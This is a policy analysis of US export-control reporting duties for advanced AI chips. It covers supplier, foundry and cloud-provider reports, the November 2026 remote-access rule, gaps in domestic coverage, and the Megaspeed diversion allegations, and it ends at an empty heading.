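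The supplier must file the reports. BIS requires a licence "to export, reexport, or transfer" the chips, so whoever sends them or hands them over needs the licence. The exclusion waives that requirement on condition that BIS gets the reports. If the duty fell on the recipient, a seller could break the law because its customer failed to email a report. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the most exact wording, assigning the reporting to the exporter, reexporter or transferor.

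An exporter sends chips out of the United States, and a reexporter sends them from one foreign country to another. A transferor passes them to a new user, or puts them to a new use, within a foreign country. If a Taiwanese server maker ships the cloud company's machines to Malaysia, it is the reexporter and must report, even though Nvidia designed the chips. The cloud company does not have to file anything when the machines arrive. If it later passes 100 of them to another American company's Malaysian subsidiary, it becomes the transferor and must report the transfer.

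Several companies may still take part in one shipment, and each could assume that another will file. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) advises companies to determine who is responsible for licensing and reporting. This is worth doing in the sales contract, because the penalty for a missing report could be severe. If the exclusion depends on the report, a supplier that doesn't file has, on a strict reading, exported the chips without a licence and would risk the $250 million fine.

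### What foundries report

Section 743.9 puts a similar duty on foundries. BIS introduced it in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) to help foundries vet new customers and to improve reporting on them, since they may be more likely to divert chips. BIS had reason to worry about diversion because Huawei had been getting processor dies from TSMC.

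Part 743 of BIS's export regulations, *Special Reporting and Notification*, contains the duty. Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, a foundry must give BIS the name, address and contact details of each "authorized" chip designer it makes advanced AI chips for. It must also name the products, state how many it sold to the designer and attach a completed know-your-customer form. A foundry can therefore report a chip it delivered on August 1 as late as November 30, while a seller covered by section 743.10 would have to report an August shipment by the start of September.

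An authorised designer meets conditions set by BIS but need not be well known. BIS also vets designers by name and keeps a list of those it has "approved". A foundry can leave any designer that is both authorised and approved out of its reports. The approved list includes Nvidia and AMD, so the foundry reports omit most of the world's new AI computing power. Designers that are neither approved nor authorised now need a licence before a foundry can send them advanced chips. Holland & Knight notes that Israeli designers can't qualify as authorised, so they need approval to avoid the licence requirement.

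The foundry reports therefore can't be used to check designers' totals, as a chip threshold would require. BIS could fix this by deleting the sentence that lets foundries leave out approved designers. TSMC already knows how many chips it makes for Nvidia, and it compiles the same figures for smaller customers. The reports still wouldn't show who ended up with the chips, because the form only covers the designer.

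### Older reports on cameras and computers

There is a precedent for requiring suppliers to report sales above a certain number of units. Since 2009, American exporters have had to report some exports of more than 100 thermal imaging cameras, mostly those sent to friendly countries without an individual licence. They file reports with BIS twice a year, giving the name and address of the consignee or end user, the model numbers, and the serial number of every camera that has one. On a literal reading, the threshold applies to each export, so an exporter could avoid it by sending two batches of 60.

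An older rule for high-performance computers is even closer to what enforcing a chip threshold would require. It covers exports of computers above a set performance level to listed higher-risk countries. By the end of the month after the export, the exporter must report the end user's name and address, the carrier, the waybill number, and the machines' performance and serial numbers. The exporter must also sign a statement that the report is accurate to the best of its knowledge.

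Section 743.10 requires reports to include a product's stock number but not its serial number, according to National Law Review's list. A stock number identifies only the type of server, so if a server turned up in Shanghai, BIS could use the monthly reports to list everyone who had received that model, but it would have to ask the server maker who had received that particular machine. BIS has collected serial numbers for computers and cameras for years, so it could reasonably ask for them here too.

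### The Chip Security Act

The reports described so far cover routine sales. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require anyone with a licence or other authorisation to export advanced chips to tell BIS promptly if they obtained credible information that a chip was somewhere other than the place named in the application, had been diverted to a different user, or had been tampered with. The bill would also require the chips to include technology that verifies their location.

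As of December 4, 2026, the bill was set to be added to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. It was not yet law, and its wording could still change.

Under a duty to report credible information, what an exporter must report depends on what it knows. Without the location technology, an exporter that never asked about its chips after delivery would seldom have anything to report. The technology would give exporters evidence whether or not they wanted it.

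The phrase "licence or other authorisation" could leave a gap. When Gigabyte shipped its servers to Malaysia in late 2025, the licence requirement for that country did not yet exist, so there may have been no application to compare with the servers' later appearance in Shanghai. The same problem could arise with chips that go to American companies under the section 743.10 exclusion, because their suppliers file monthly reports instead of applying for licences. It would be easy to add a line to the bill that treats the destination in a monthly report like the destination in an application.

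### Domestic sales

No current US law appears to require suppliers to report large domestic sales of AI chips. The November 2026 rule doesn't, because a domestic sale is not an export. It is also not a "transfer (in-country)", which the regulations define as a change within a foreign country, according to National Law Review.

The table shows how much BIS would learn about the same 4,000 chips in different places.

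| Buyer and location | Licence needed? | What BIS receives |
|---|---|---|
| American company in Texas | No | No regular report |
| American company in Malaysia | No, if the supplier reports | A monthly report naming the buyer and its parent |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Yes | A licence application |
| Japanese company in Japan | Usually not | An export filing, if the chips leave from the United States |

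BIS therefore receives a detailed monthly record of an American company's chips in Malaysia but nothing about the same company's chips in Texas. That is reasonable if the only aim is to keep chips from reaching China, but it makes little sense for a reporting threshold meant to find everyone who could train a very large model, since most companies known to have that ability are American.

Some existing laws come close to covering domestic sales. In January 2026, BIS allowed suppliers to apply for licences to sell certain chips to China, on conditions published in the Federal Register. One condition is that total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States. To show that it meets this condition, a supplier has to add up its domestic sales, but the condition does not require it to list its American buyers.

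Accounting rules require public companies to disclose when a single customer provides at least 10% of their revenue, but not to name the customer. The rule is meant to warn investors when a company depends on too few customers. Nvidia's revenue was $130 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, so its threshold was $13 billion, enough to buy more than 400,000 H100s. The rule therefore wouldn't help BIS find a cluster of 4,000 chips.

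### Whether the government has the authority

BIS's authority over exported chips is fairly secure, but the dispute about the November 2026 rule concerns rented computing power. BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale adds that BIS had asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. Congress has not passed the act.

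This is a good argument against parts of the data centre control, but it hardly affects section 743.10. A supplier reports under that section because it moved a physical chip to or within a foreign country, and ECRA lets BIS regulate such movements. The licence requirement for the five countries is also separate from the data centre control, so a court could strike down one and leave the other. Companies may struggle even to bring such a case, because ECRA exempts BIS's actions from most of the usual law on challenging agencies in court.

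A domestic reporting duty would need a different statute. The obvious candidate is the Defense Production Act, which BIS already uses to make American companies report some of their sales. Each year, companies must report contracts to sell defence goods or services abroad if the contracts come with offset agreements, which are side deals in which the seller promises the buying country something extra, such as local production. BIS reminded companies of this duty in May in *Reporting for Calendar Year 2025 on Offsets Agreements* (2026). The duty applies only to offset agreements worth more than $5 million, so it has a minimum size, like a chip threshold.

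The comparison is imperfect because Congress wrote the offset duty into the act, while a chip-reporting duty would have to rely on the act's general power to collect information, as the 2023 order did. Critics of that order said Congress meant the act for defence production, not for regulating AI. That objection seems stronger against questions about a model's safety tests than against a count of chips, which are an industrial product with obvious military uses. Still, a permanent duty to report every large sale goes beyond the occasional surveys BIS usually carries out under the act. Congress also has to renew most of the act from time to time, so the duty could lapse.

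A new law would avoid these problems. In 1974 the Supreme Court upheld rules that made banks report large cash transactions by their customers. A duty to report large chip sales would closely resemble those rules. The 2024 framework proposed roughly this duty, though Congress would have to choose a threshold that suits chip orders as well as clusters.

### Trade secrets

Customers who worry that chip reports will reveal their plans have some legal protection. ECRA bars officials from releasing such information unless the Commerce Secretary decides that release is in the national interest. The Defense Production Act has a similar rule for information that companies give in confidence. These rules would stop a competitor from getting the reports through a public records request, but they would not prevent someone from stealing them by hacking.

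A report's sensitivity depends a lot on when the supplier files it. Under section 743.10, suppliers report chips that have already shipped. A rival that stole the reports would learn about new capacity perhaps a few weeks or months before it came into use. BIS's 2024 proposal would have covered plans for the next six months, which would have been much more useful to a rival. Reporting orders when customers sign them would raise the same problem, since a customer may sign a large order a year before delivery. A regulator has to accept this risk if it wants early warning, but it can wait until the chips ship if it only wants an accurate list of holders.

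BIS could also reduce the damage from a leak by storing customers' names and purchase quantities in separate databases, so that someone who broke into one would not get both. This would make it slower to add up sales by parent company, but BIS only needs to add them up once a month.

### The burden on suppliers

Holland & Knight says the November 2026 changes create "a significant new compliance burden" across the chip and AI supply chain. Most of that burden comes from the licences and from investigating data centres' customers. The monthly report is a small part of it, since a seller already has most of the information it needs for the report in its order system. The ultimate parent takes more work to identify, but the seller has to do that anyway to know whether the exclusion applies. Additional end users are probably the hardest item, because the seller has to ask the buyer about them.

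The deadline is harder to defend. A supplier that ships servers on Monday, November 30, must report them the next day. The first reports were due 12 days after the rule took effect. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the public comment period, which runs until January 19, doesn't delay compliance. BIS publishes instructions on its website for claiming exclusions and warns that the instructions may change. Giving suppliers until the middle of the month would delay the reports by two weeks and probably make them more accurate.

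According to *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), the Commerce Department is also emphasizing enforcement of export controls more and engaging with industry less. That is a bad combination for a new reporting duty. Nvidia can hire lawyers to interpret an unclear instruction, but a reseller with ten employees may have to guess, and a wrong guess could cost it twice the value of the shipment.

A domestic reporting duty would take a modest amount of work in total. BIS estimated that its 2024 proposal would take companies 5,000 hours a year and that at most 15 of them would be above the thresholds. A supplier-based rule would involve more companies but require much less work from each. At a threshold of 50 million TPP, there could be at most about 1,800 holders worldwide outside the five largest owners. If each of them bought chips from three suppliers every month, and each report took an hour, suppliers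 would spend about 65,000 hours a year on reports, the work of roughly 35 full-time employees across the industry.

That estimate counts only sales to companies above the threshold. To catch buyers who split their orders, suppliers would have to report many smaller sales too, and the cost would fall mainly on resellers that handle a few servers at a time. BIS could let these resellers send in their ordinary invoices and extract the figures itself. This would mean more work for BIS, but it would get records that the resellers had made for their own accounts before anyone asked for a report.

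## Reporting rented computing power

An invoice for AI chips names the company that bought them, but that company may rent them to someone else. Suppose the Texas cloud company's 4,000 chips are H100s and a developer rents all of them for 90 days to train a model. At 40% utilisation, the chips can perform about 1.2 × 10^25 operations in that time, enough for the EU to presume that the model carries systemic risk. Nvidia, the server maker and every distributor could report all their sales accurately without mentioning the developer, because it never bought a chip.

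Sales records can also miss training runs at the frontier. A developer that rents 32,500 H100s from a large cloud provider for 90 days can perform 10^26 operations. The provider may have bought the chips two years earlier, and the training run involves no new chip sale. A regulator with only sales records would know that the provider owned many chips, but not that the developer had used them for the run.

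A cloud provider's rental contract and usage bills name the developer renting the chips. A rule about who uses chips therefore has to require cloud providers to report, or rely on developers to report their own use.

### Cloud providers as regulatory intermediaries

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Egan and Heim proposed that the US government make cloud providers check who their customers are, as banks do, and report high-risk ones. They saw an advantage over controls on chip sales because a provider can limit how much computing power a customer gets and cut the customer off at any time, while a chip seller loses control of the chips at delivery.

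Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues developed the idea in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which proposes that providers secure AI systems, keep records for policymakers, verify what customers are doing and act against those who break the rules. Enforcing a reporting threshold mainly requires the records. Verification is a much bigger job, because the provider has to judge a customer's work instead of copying figures from a bill.

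Providers also measure how long customers use chips, which chip sellers can't do. A developer can stay below a threshold on the number of chips by training on fewer chips for longer, but this doesn't reduce its chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, 10^26 operations take about 70 million H100-hours, whether the developer uses 32,500 chips for 90 days or 8,000 for a year. A threshold on chip-hours over any twelve months would cover both training runs.

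Reporting by cloud providers only works for developers that rent computing power. When Google trains a model on its own TPUs in its own data centres, the provider and the developer are the same company, so a report from Google Cloud would be buyer reporting.

### What a provider can observe

| Evidence | What the provider usually has | What it can't tell from this |
|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | A name, a contract and payment details | Who controls the customer, or whom the customer is working for |
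| Chips reserved | The exact number and type | Whether the customer is using them all |
| Hours | Start and end times for each machine | How efficiently the software runs |
| Network traffic | The volume between machines, and in and out of the site | The content, if the customer encrypts it |
| Power | The draw of each server or rack | Which program is running |
| Purpose of the work | Whatever the customer says | Whether that is true |
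| Model produced | Usually nothing | Its size, abilities and whereabouts |

Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues argue that providers already have most of the non-confidential data they need to work out a job's type, such as training or serving users, and how much computing it has used.

Network traffic and power use indicate the type of workload. During pretraining, thousands of chips work in sync for weeks, exchanging huge amounts of data with one another and sending little outside. Their power use stays high day and night, apart from short dips when the chips wait for data or the developer saves its progress. A chatbot's servers receive a stream of small requests from outside, and the load usually rises and falls with its users' working day.

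Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from other work, because the model has to generate many answers for scoring. This takes the same arithmetic as serving users, so much of the work looks like running a chatbot, except that few requests come from outside. As developers devote more of their compute to this stage, providers will find it harder to identify training.

The amount of computing is easier to establish. The Texas company's 90-day rental comes to 8.64 million chip-hours, which allows at most 3.1 × 10^25 operations at the H100's peak speed for 16-bit numbers. The provider can calculate this limit from its bill without looking at the customer's software. Only the developer knows the true figure, which is probably less than half as large.

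Providers seldom know what a customer's model can do or where its weights (the trained parameters) go. BIS addressed the second problem in the rescinded *AI Diffusion Rule*. A provider that helped certain foreign customers train a model was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export it. If so, the provider had to apply for any licence required or tell the customer of its duty to apply. This works when the customer doesn't know the law, but a customer who intends to break it can deny planning to export the model.

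Some companies know much less than the table suggests. A landlord that provides floor space and electricity to companies with their own servers may know only how much power each tenant draws. A rule should require whoever rents out the chips to report, and require the landlord only to confirm that the tenant exists.

### The January 2024 proposal

The Commerce Department proposed something close to a usage report in January 2024. American cloud providers would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers and make sure that foreign resellers of their services did the same. They would also have had to report, within 15 days, any transaction that could let a foreign customer train a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. The report would have included the customer's name, the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates of the training run, and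 the type of chip.

Some of those fields are on the provider's bill, but the provider would have had to get the number of operations from the customer or estimate it from chip-hours.

The proposal did not cover American customers, although most frontier developers are American. It was meant to stop foreign hackers from using American servers, so it covered ordinary web hosting as well as AI training. To find out which customers were foreign, a provider would have had to ask all of them, including people renting a single server for a website.

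Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule. The AI reports were based on President Biden's 2023 order, which has been revoked. Commerce could probably still adopt the identity checks without new legislation, because they were based on an order that President Trump signed in January 2021.

### What triggers section 744.24

The November 2026 rule addresses computing power rented abroad. National Law Review (2026) explains that Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips in the mid-2020s but apparently could rent time on them in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

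Section 744.24 requires a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies from listed countries. The listed countries are China, Macau and those under US arms embargoes, such as Russia and Iran. A company also counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of them. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that the centre provides, or will provide, this much computing power to such companies.

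The threshold applies to what these companies rent, regardless of the size of the data centre. A site that rents 700 H100s to a Chinese developer stays below it even if the site has 100,000, while a site that rents 800 to that developer exceeds it even if it has no others. WilmerHale notes that there is no exception for foreign sites run by American companies.

Access "for" a listed-country company counts too, even if another company signs the rental contract. According to Holland & Knight, this covers a customer from elsewhere that trains or helps to train models for a Chinese company, or provides models to one. If a Singapore start-up rents 1,000 H100s to train a model under contract for a firm in Beijing, the data centre is above the threshold. If the start-up instead provides one model to 500 clients and one of them is Chinese, it is unclear how much of the cluster should count.

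### The supplier's duty to ask

The supplier has to obtain information about the data centre's KYC checks and be able to give it to BIS. The checks must cover whether companies or people from listed countries directly or indirectly own or control any of the centre's customers. For example, a server maker selling to a data centre in Japan has to ask how the centre screens its customers.

If the centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The supplier can't proceed as if no licence were required until it has resolved the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer conclude that suppliers can no longer treat missing customer information as evidence that they don't need a licence.

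This is the rule's most useful idea for anyone designing a reporting threshold, because suppliers no longer benefit from not asking. A supplier that can't get an answer must at least wait for a licence, and may lose the sale. It will therefore press the data centre for the answer, and the data centre will press its customers. Many existing rental contracts don't require customers to provide this information, so the parties may have to renegotiate them.

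The supplier still relies on the data centre's checks. A data centre with thorough procedures on paper can be careless in practice, and the supplier will rarely be able to tell. The supplier also keeps the information in its own files until BIS asks for it, so the duty doesn't give BIS a list of who is renting chips.

### Linked sites and later changes of use

The rule counts linked sites together, so three linked sites that each rent 300 H100s to the same Chinese company provide a total of 14.2 million TPP, which is above the threshold. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves listed-country customers from the rest. That would make the total much easier to measure, but it would leave machines idle when one group of customers is busy and the other isn't.

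A data centre may also change its customers long after the chips arrive. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer (in-country)", even if the chips stay in the same building with the same operator. The company holding the chips then needs a licence, whether or not it took part in the original sale.

Suppose a data centre in Osaka has 10,000 H100s and rents 600 of them to a Chinese developer in December. In March the developer asks for another 200, which would bring the total to 800 H100s, or 12.7 million TPP. The operator needs a licence before it agrees. It hasn't bought any chips since the original shipment, so its supplier has no reason to know about the request. The monthly reports under section 743.10 couldn't reveal it either, because they cover shipments, not rentals.

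BIS tries to make sure the operator knows the rule. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), a supplier that ships covered chips without a licence must tell the recipient that such a change would need authorisation and that the recipient must follow BIS's KYC guidance. The supplier must also keep a record of the notice. An operator that received the notice will find it hard to claim later that it didn't know the rule, but BIS still depends on the operator to add up its own rentals and come forward.

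### Arrangements that already existed

Data centres that were already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to listed-country companies need a licence by February 17, 2027, to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer point out that the licence must be granted by then, not just applied for, so whether an operator can continue depends partly on how fast BIS works. The rule also doesn't define "significant volume". A&O Shearman think it's reasonable to expect the term to cover anything above 12 million TPP. That is sensible, but operators below that level still can't tell whether they need a licence.

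A 2023 rule can also affect smaller operators. It requires a licence to send chips abroad "for" a Chinese company, and BIS now says that this has always covered data centres where such a company uses more than half of the computing power. For example, a site with 500 H100s that rents 300 to a Chinese developer provides it with only 4.7 million TPP, well below the new threshold, but this is 60% of the site's capacity. BIS advises companies that broke the 2023 rule to disclose the violation voluntarily.

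Those disclosures could tell BIS much about past rentals. But they will be incomplete, because a company that comes forward admits to a violation, and many operators believed in good faith that renting was legal. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier arrangements "contestable", so some companies may prefer to wait and dispute those claims if BIS discovers their rentals.

### The exemption for recommender systems

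The licence requirement doesn't apply if a listed-country company uses the computing power only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products, services or content. Online retailers and social media companies run large systems of this kind. BIS considers these systems less of a threat to national security. The exemption doesn't cover any system that generates text, images, software or other content, or that contains a model that does.

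Anyone who relies on the exemption must send BIS a report with the name of the company, the aggregate TPP it gets and the checks used to support the claim. This is the only part of section 744.24 that works like a usage report, and it covers the use that BIS is least worried about.

It also depends on how the customer uses the system, which is the kind of fact that providers are worst at establishing. To qualify, the customer has to use the system "exclusively" for recommendations. A provider can confirm that a shopping company has rented 2,000 H100s, but it may not notice if the company trains a language model on them at night. Traffic and power records might raise a suspicion, but an honest provider would still have to rely heavily on the customer's word.

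### A licensing rule rather than a usage report

Under section 744.24, BIS learns about a rental only if somebody applies for a licence, claims the exemption or answers an inquiry. The table shows what BIS would routinely learn about rentals that began after the rule took effect, leaving aside the older 50% test.

| Who rents, and where | Licence needed under section 744.24? | What BIS receives |
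|---|---|---|
| Chinese company, 700 H100s in Japan | No | Nothing |
| Chinese company, 800 H100s in Japan, to train a chatbot | Yes | A licence application |
| Chinese company, 800 H100s in Japan, only for recommendations | No | The exemption report |
| American company, 32,500 H100s in Japan | No | Nothing |
| Chinese company, 800 H100s in Texas | No | Nothing |
| American company, 32,500 H100s in Texas | No | Nothing |

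National Law Review points out that the rentals in Texas fall outside the section because, like domestic sales, they involve no export. The January 2024 proposal could have covered the Chinese customer in Texas if the rental was big enough to train the kind of model the proposal described. Neither measure would have made a provider report the largest American developers.

BIS could turn section 744.24 into a reporting rule with few changes. Data centres covered by the section already need to identify each customer's ultimate parent and calculate the TPP that customer can use. They could send BIS this information every quarter for all customers above some size, whatever their nationality. The obstacle is legal authority, since BIS has a much weaker claim to regulate a Japanese company's rentals to American customers than its rentals to Chinese ones.

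### The remote-user lists of January 2026

BIS asks for more detail when suppliers want to sell chips directly to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule on chips such as Nvidia's H200, requires each applicant to list the intended remote users of any chips the buyer will rent out. The list covers users that are in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, Cuba, North Korea or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The supplier must get the names from the buyer or from someone else in the transaction.

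The rule sets no minimum for these lists, so they must include even a customer who plans to rent one server. The applicant must also send BIS a description of the buyer's know-your-customer (KYC) procedures. If the buyer rents out computing power, the supplier has to verify that the buyer won't transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to any undisclosed party without BIS's permission. This requirement goes further than a usage bill because it covers the model itself, but BIS would struggle to find out whether a cloud company in Shanghai had complied.

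The lists may not show who actually uses the chips, because they are written before the chips arrive and name the users the buyer intends to serve. A cloud company's customers change, and the rule sets no schedule for updating the names, though BIS could make updates a condition of a licence. The rule also doesn't require the lists to state how much computing power each user will get, so a list could name 50 users without showing that one of them will get 90% of the chips. BIS says it will routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant parts of the applications. It expected only about 100 more applications a year, so its staff could at least read them all.

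### The Remote Access Security Act

The doubts about BIS's authority over rented computing power matter most when a chip stays in one place, such as a data center in Osaka, and only its remote user changes. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, Wiley's lawyers think the November rule considerably narrows BIS's old position that such rentals were exempt, but does not entirely reverse it.

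The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS restrict foreign adversaries' use of cloud services to access AI chips and other controlled technology. The bill has some bipartisan support, according to WilmerHale. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

A court could uphold the licence requirement for new shipments but reject it for later changes of customer. An operator could then import chips for a permitted use and rent them to anyone afterwards. The act would make that ruling much less likely. However, WilmerHale describes the act as restricting access, so requiring regular reports on who rents chips would probably take a further provision, especially for American customers.

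### Customer privacy

A usage report can reveal more than a sales report. A chip order shows that a company plans to grow, while a rental record shows when a particular training run started, how large it was and when it ended. A rival could use that to guess when the model will be released. Customers already trust their cloud provider with this information, even when that provider is a competitor, as Google is for Anthropic. But they haven't agreed to share it with a government, whose database could be breached.

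Foreign customers may worry most about the American government. If providers had to report every large rental to BIS, a European hospital group or car maker might prefer a local provider that didn't. BIS could require that provider to report as well, since its chips would probably be American, but then a European government would object.

How much privacy customers lose depends largely on the threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews treaty proposals whose lowest thresholds for regulating a model range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. At 40% utilisation, 10^21 operations take about 700 H100-hours, which a student could use by renting one eight-chip server for less than four days. Reporting at that level would expose a huge number of harmless customers and make the few that matter hard to find. At 10^25 operations, or 7 million H100-hours,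 a customer paying $2 per H100-hour would spend around $14 million, and very few private individuals spend that much on computing.

To enforce a threshold, a regulator needs the provider to report each customer's name and ultimate parent, the type of chip, the chip-hours and the dates. The provider can do this without looking at the customer's data, code or model. The privacy objection is therefore fairly weak against a high threshold on chip-hours. It is much stronger against a duty to verify the purpose of the work, because a provider could do that reliably only by inspecting what the customer runs.

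### Several providers at once

A developer can stay under a reporting threshold by renting from several providers, just as a buyer can by splitting an order among several sellers. If the threshold is 10 million H100-hours a year and a developer uses 6 million at each of three providers, no provider has to report the use. The developer's total is 18 million H100-hours, or about 2.6 × 10^25 operations at 40% utilisation.

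The developer could spread the work across three providers without training a single model at all three simultaneously, which is awkward because links between providers are slower than links inside a building. It could pretrain the model at one provider, copy the weights to a second for reinforcement learning and use a third to generate training data. It could also stop halfway through pretraining, save its progress and continue elsewhere. Each provider would have a truthful record of a medium-sized job.

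The remedy is the same as for split orders. Providers would report rentals well below the threshold, perhaps from 1 million H100-hours a year, and the government would add up the rentals for each ultimate parent company. A developer that wanted to use 70 million hours without being reported would then need more than 70 providers. Customers would have less privacy, since the government would receive records of many that never cross the threshold, but it could delete those records after a year.

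Subletting is harder to deal with. A provider may rent 5,000 chips to a broker that then rents them to 40 developers. The provider's report would then name only the broker. Requiring the broker to report its own customers solves this if the broker is honest and within the government's jurisdiction. The government would also have to avoid counting the same chip-hours twice, once for the broker and once for the developer.

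Many developers both own and rent chips, so the government would need to combine sales reports, which count chips, with rental reports, which count chip-hours. A company that buys 3,000 H100s and rents another 3,000 for six months has access to 6,000 chips for half the year. It can use at most about 39 million chip-hours that year, 26 million on its own chips and 13 million on rented ones. If the company rents some of its own chips to others, the government has to subtract those hours.

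## Where supplier records lose track of chips

Supplier records can be wrong about who uses a chip, who owns it and where it is. An invoice is most accurate on the day the chips arrive. Afterwards the buyer can rent them out, move them, sell them, pledge them to a bank or scrap them, and the invoice stays the same. Some invoices are misleading from the start because the company named on them is buying for someone else.

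| What goes wrong | What the supplier's record still shows | Could the supplier have known? |
|---|---|---|
| The named buyer is acting for another company | A real company with a real address | Often, by asking who owns the buyer and who is paying |
| The chips move after delivery | The original site | Not at the sale, but perhaps later, from a repair request or a visit |
| The company that holds the chips gets a new owner | The old parent company | At the next order, if it asks again |
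| The sale happened before any duty to report it | An old invoice, if the supplier kept it | Yes |
| The owner resells or scraps the chips | The first owner | Seldom |

Most of the public evidence about these failures concerns chips that reached Chinese companies despite US export controls, because investigators and journalists have focused on those cases.

### Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries

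A supplier can record the buyer correctly and still misjudge whether the sale is legal. In November 2023, BIS began requiring a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, even if the company itself operated elsewhere. The AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement to another part of the regulations in January 2025. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, exporters could not tell whether the older requirement still applied, as lawyers at Crowell & Moring explain on the firm's blog, CM Trade Law.

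BIS answered more than a year later, on May 31, 2026, that the 2023 requirement had applied all along. By then, exporters may have sent hundreds of thousands of chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia, according to one industry source cited in Khaleej Times' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026). Nvidia said it could not have made such sales, because the Commerce Department had told it in a separate letter that it needed a licence. If so, the source's figure looks high, unless many of the chips came from server makers and resellers that the letter did not bind.

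Suppliers could usually have identified these buyers, since a large Chinese company seldom hides that it owns a subsidiary bearing its name. If suppliers made a mistake, they misunderstood the law. Monthly reports naming each buyer's ultimate parent would have let BIS count the sales and notice the misunderstanding within weeks. Without such reports, the best public figure for these sales comes from one anonymous person. The guidance also let legitimate data centres keep using chips they already had, so any that went to these subsidiaries are probably still there.

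### Megaspeed

The most prominent investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023 by Alice Huang (no relation to Nvidia's Jensen Huang). Nvidia approved Megaspeed as a partner within four days, and the company became its largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to *Nvidia Blackwell Tech Used At China Site Tied To Alice Huang*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV Profit. Megaspeed's affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. At $31,000 per H100, that would buy up to 148,000 chips, or fewer if the total includes whole servers. Any reporting threshold in the thousands of chips would have covered the group.

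The Commerce and Justice departments described their investigation in a joint statement on November 16, 2026. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) sets out the sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring for chip diversion |
| May 2025 | Investigators ask Nvidia for its records of direct or indirect sales to Megaspeed |
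| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list |
| June 2025 | BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspect Megaspeed in person and interview its chief executive |
| Later | The Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation |

Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell' list* reports that Nvidia made its decision before the inspection, so the inspection may not have prompted it. The departments gave no reason for the decision and announced no charges against Megaspeed. On November 23, 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to its trade blacklist, the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" of their "being or becoming involved" in diversion, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. BIS could make that finding without proving that any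 chips had been diverted.

The claim that Megaspeed diverted chips is still an allegation, and there are two versions of it. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites an October 2025 investigation which claimed that Megaspeed had helped move about $2 billion worth of chips to China. According to *Speedmatrix Among Three Malaysian Firms Added To US Trade Blacklist*, the New York Times reported that the chips stayed in a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, where a Megaspeed subsidiary called Speedmatrix ran them for the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The data centre's owner, YTL, called the allegations unsubstantiated, and Megaspeed denies breaking any export rules.

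The delivery addresses in the suppliers' records are out of date if the chips went to China, but if the chips stayed in Johor, the addresses are right and only Alibaba's name is missing. In early November 2026, Jensen Huang said Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments of its GPUs and "counted every one", according to Asianet Newsable's *Jensen Huang Says Nvidia Counted All GPUs At Firm Under Probe*. Nvidia could have counted every chip in Johor and found none missing even if Alibaba was using all of them, which may help explain why the company was so confident.

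Huang repeated in his written Senate testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. He had commercial reasons to think well of the company, and he knew few details about it. He told House members that he couldn't recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or whether Megaspeed had subsidiaries, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). A chief executive's memory is weak evidence about what is in the company's sales system, but a duty to file would at least have made someone at Nvidia look up the answers.

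The source of a buyer's money can also help identify the company behind a purchase. Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance to rent computing power and took some of their assets as collateral, according to an unnamed person cited in The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*. The same person said such prepayments are common in the industry, and Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips. An invoice made out to Speedmatrix would not mention Apex, but a supplier might have learned of the prepayment by asking how a company founded in 2023 could afford billions of dollars' worth of hardware.

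### What regular reports would have changed

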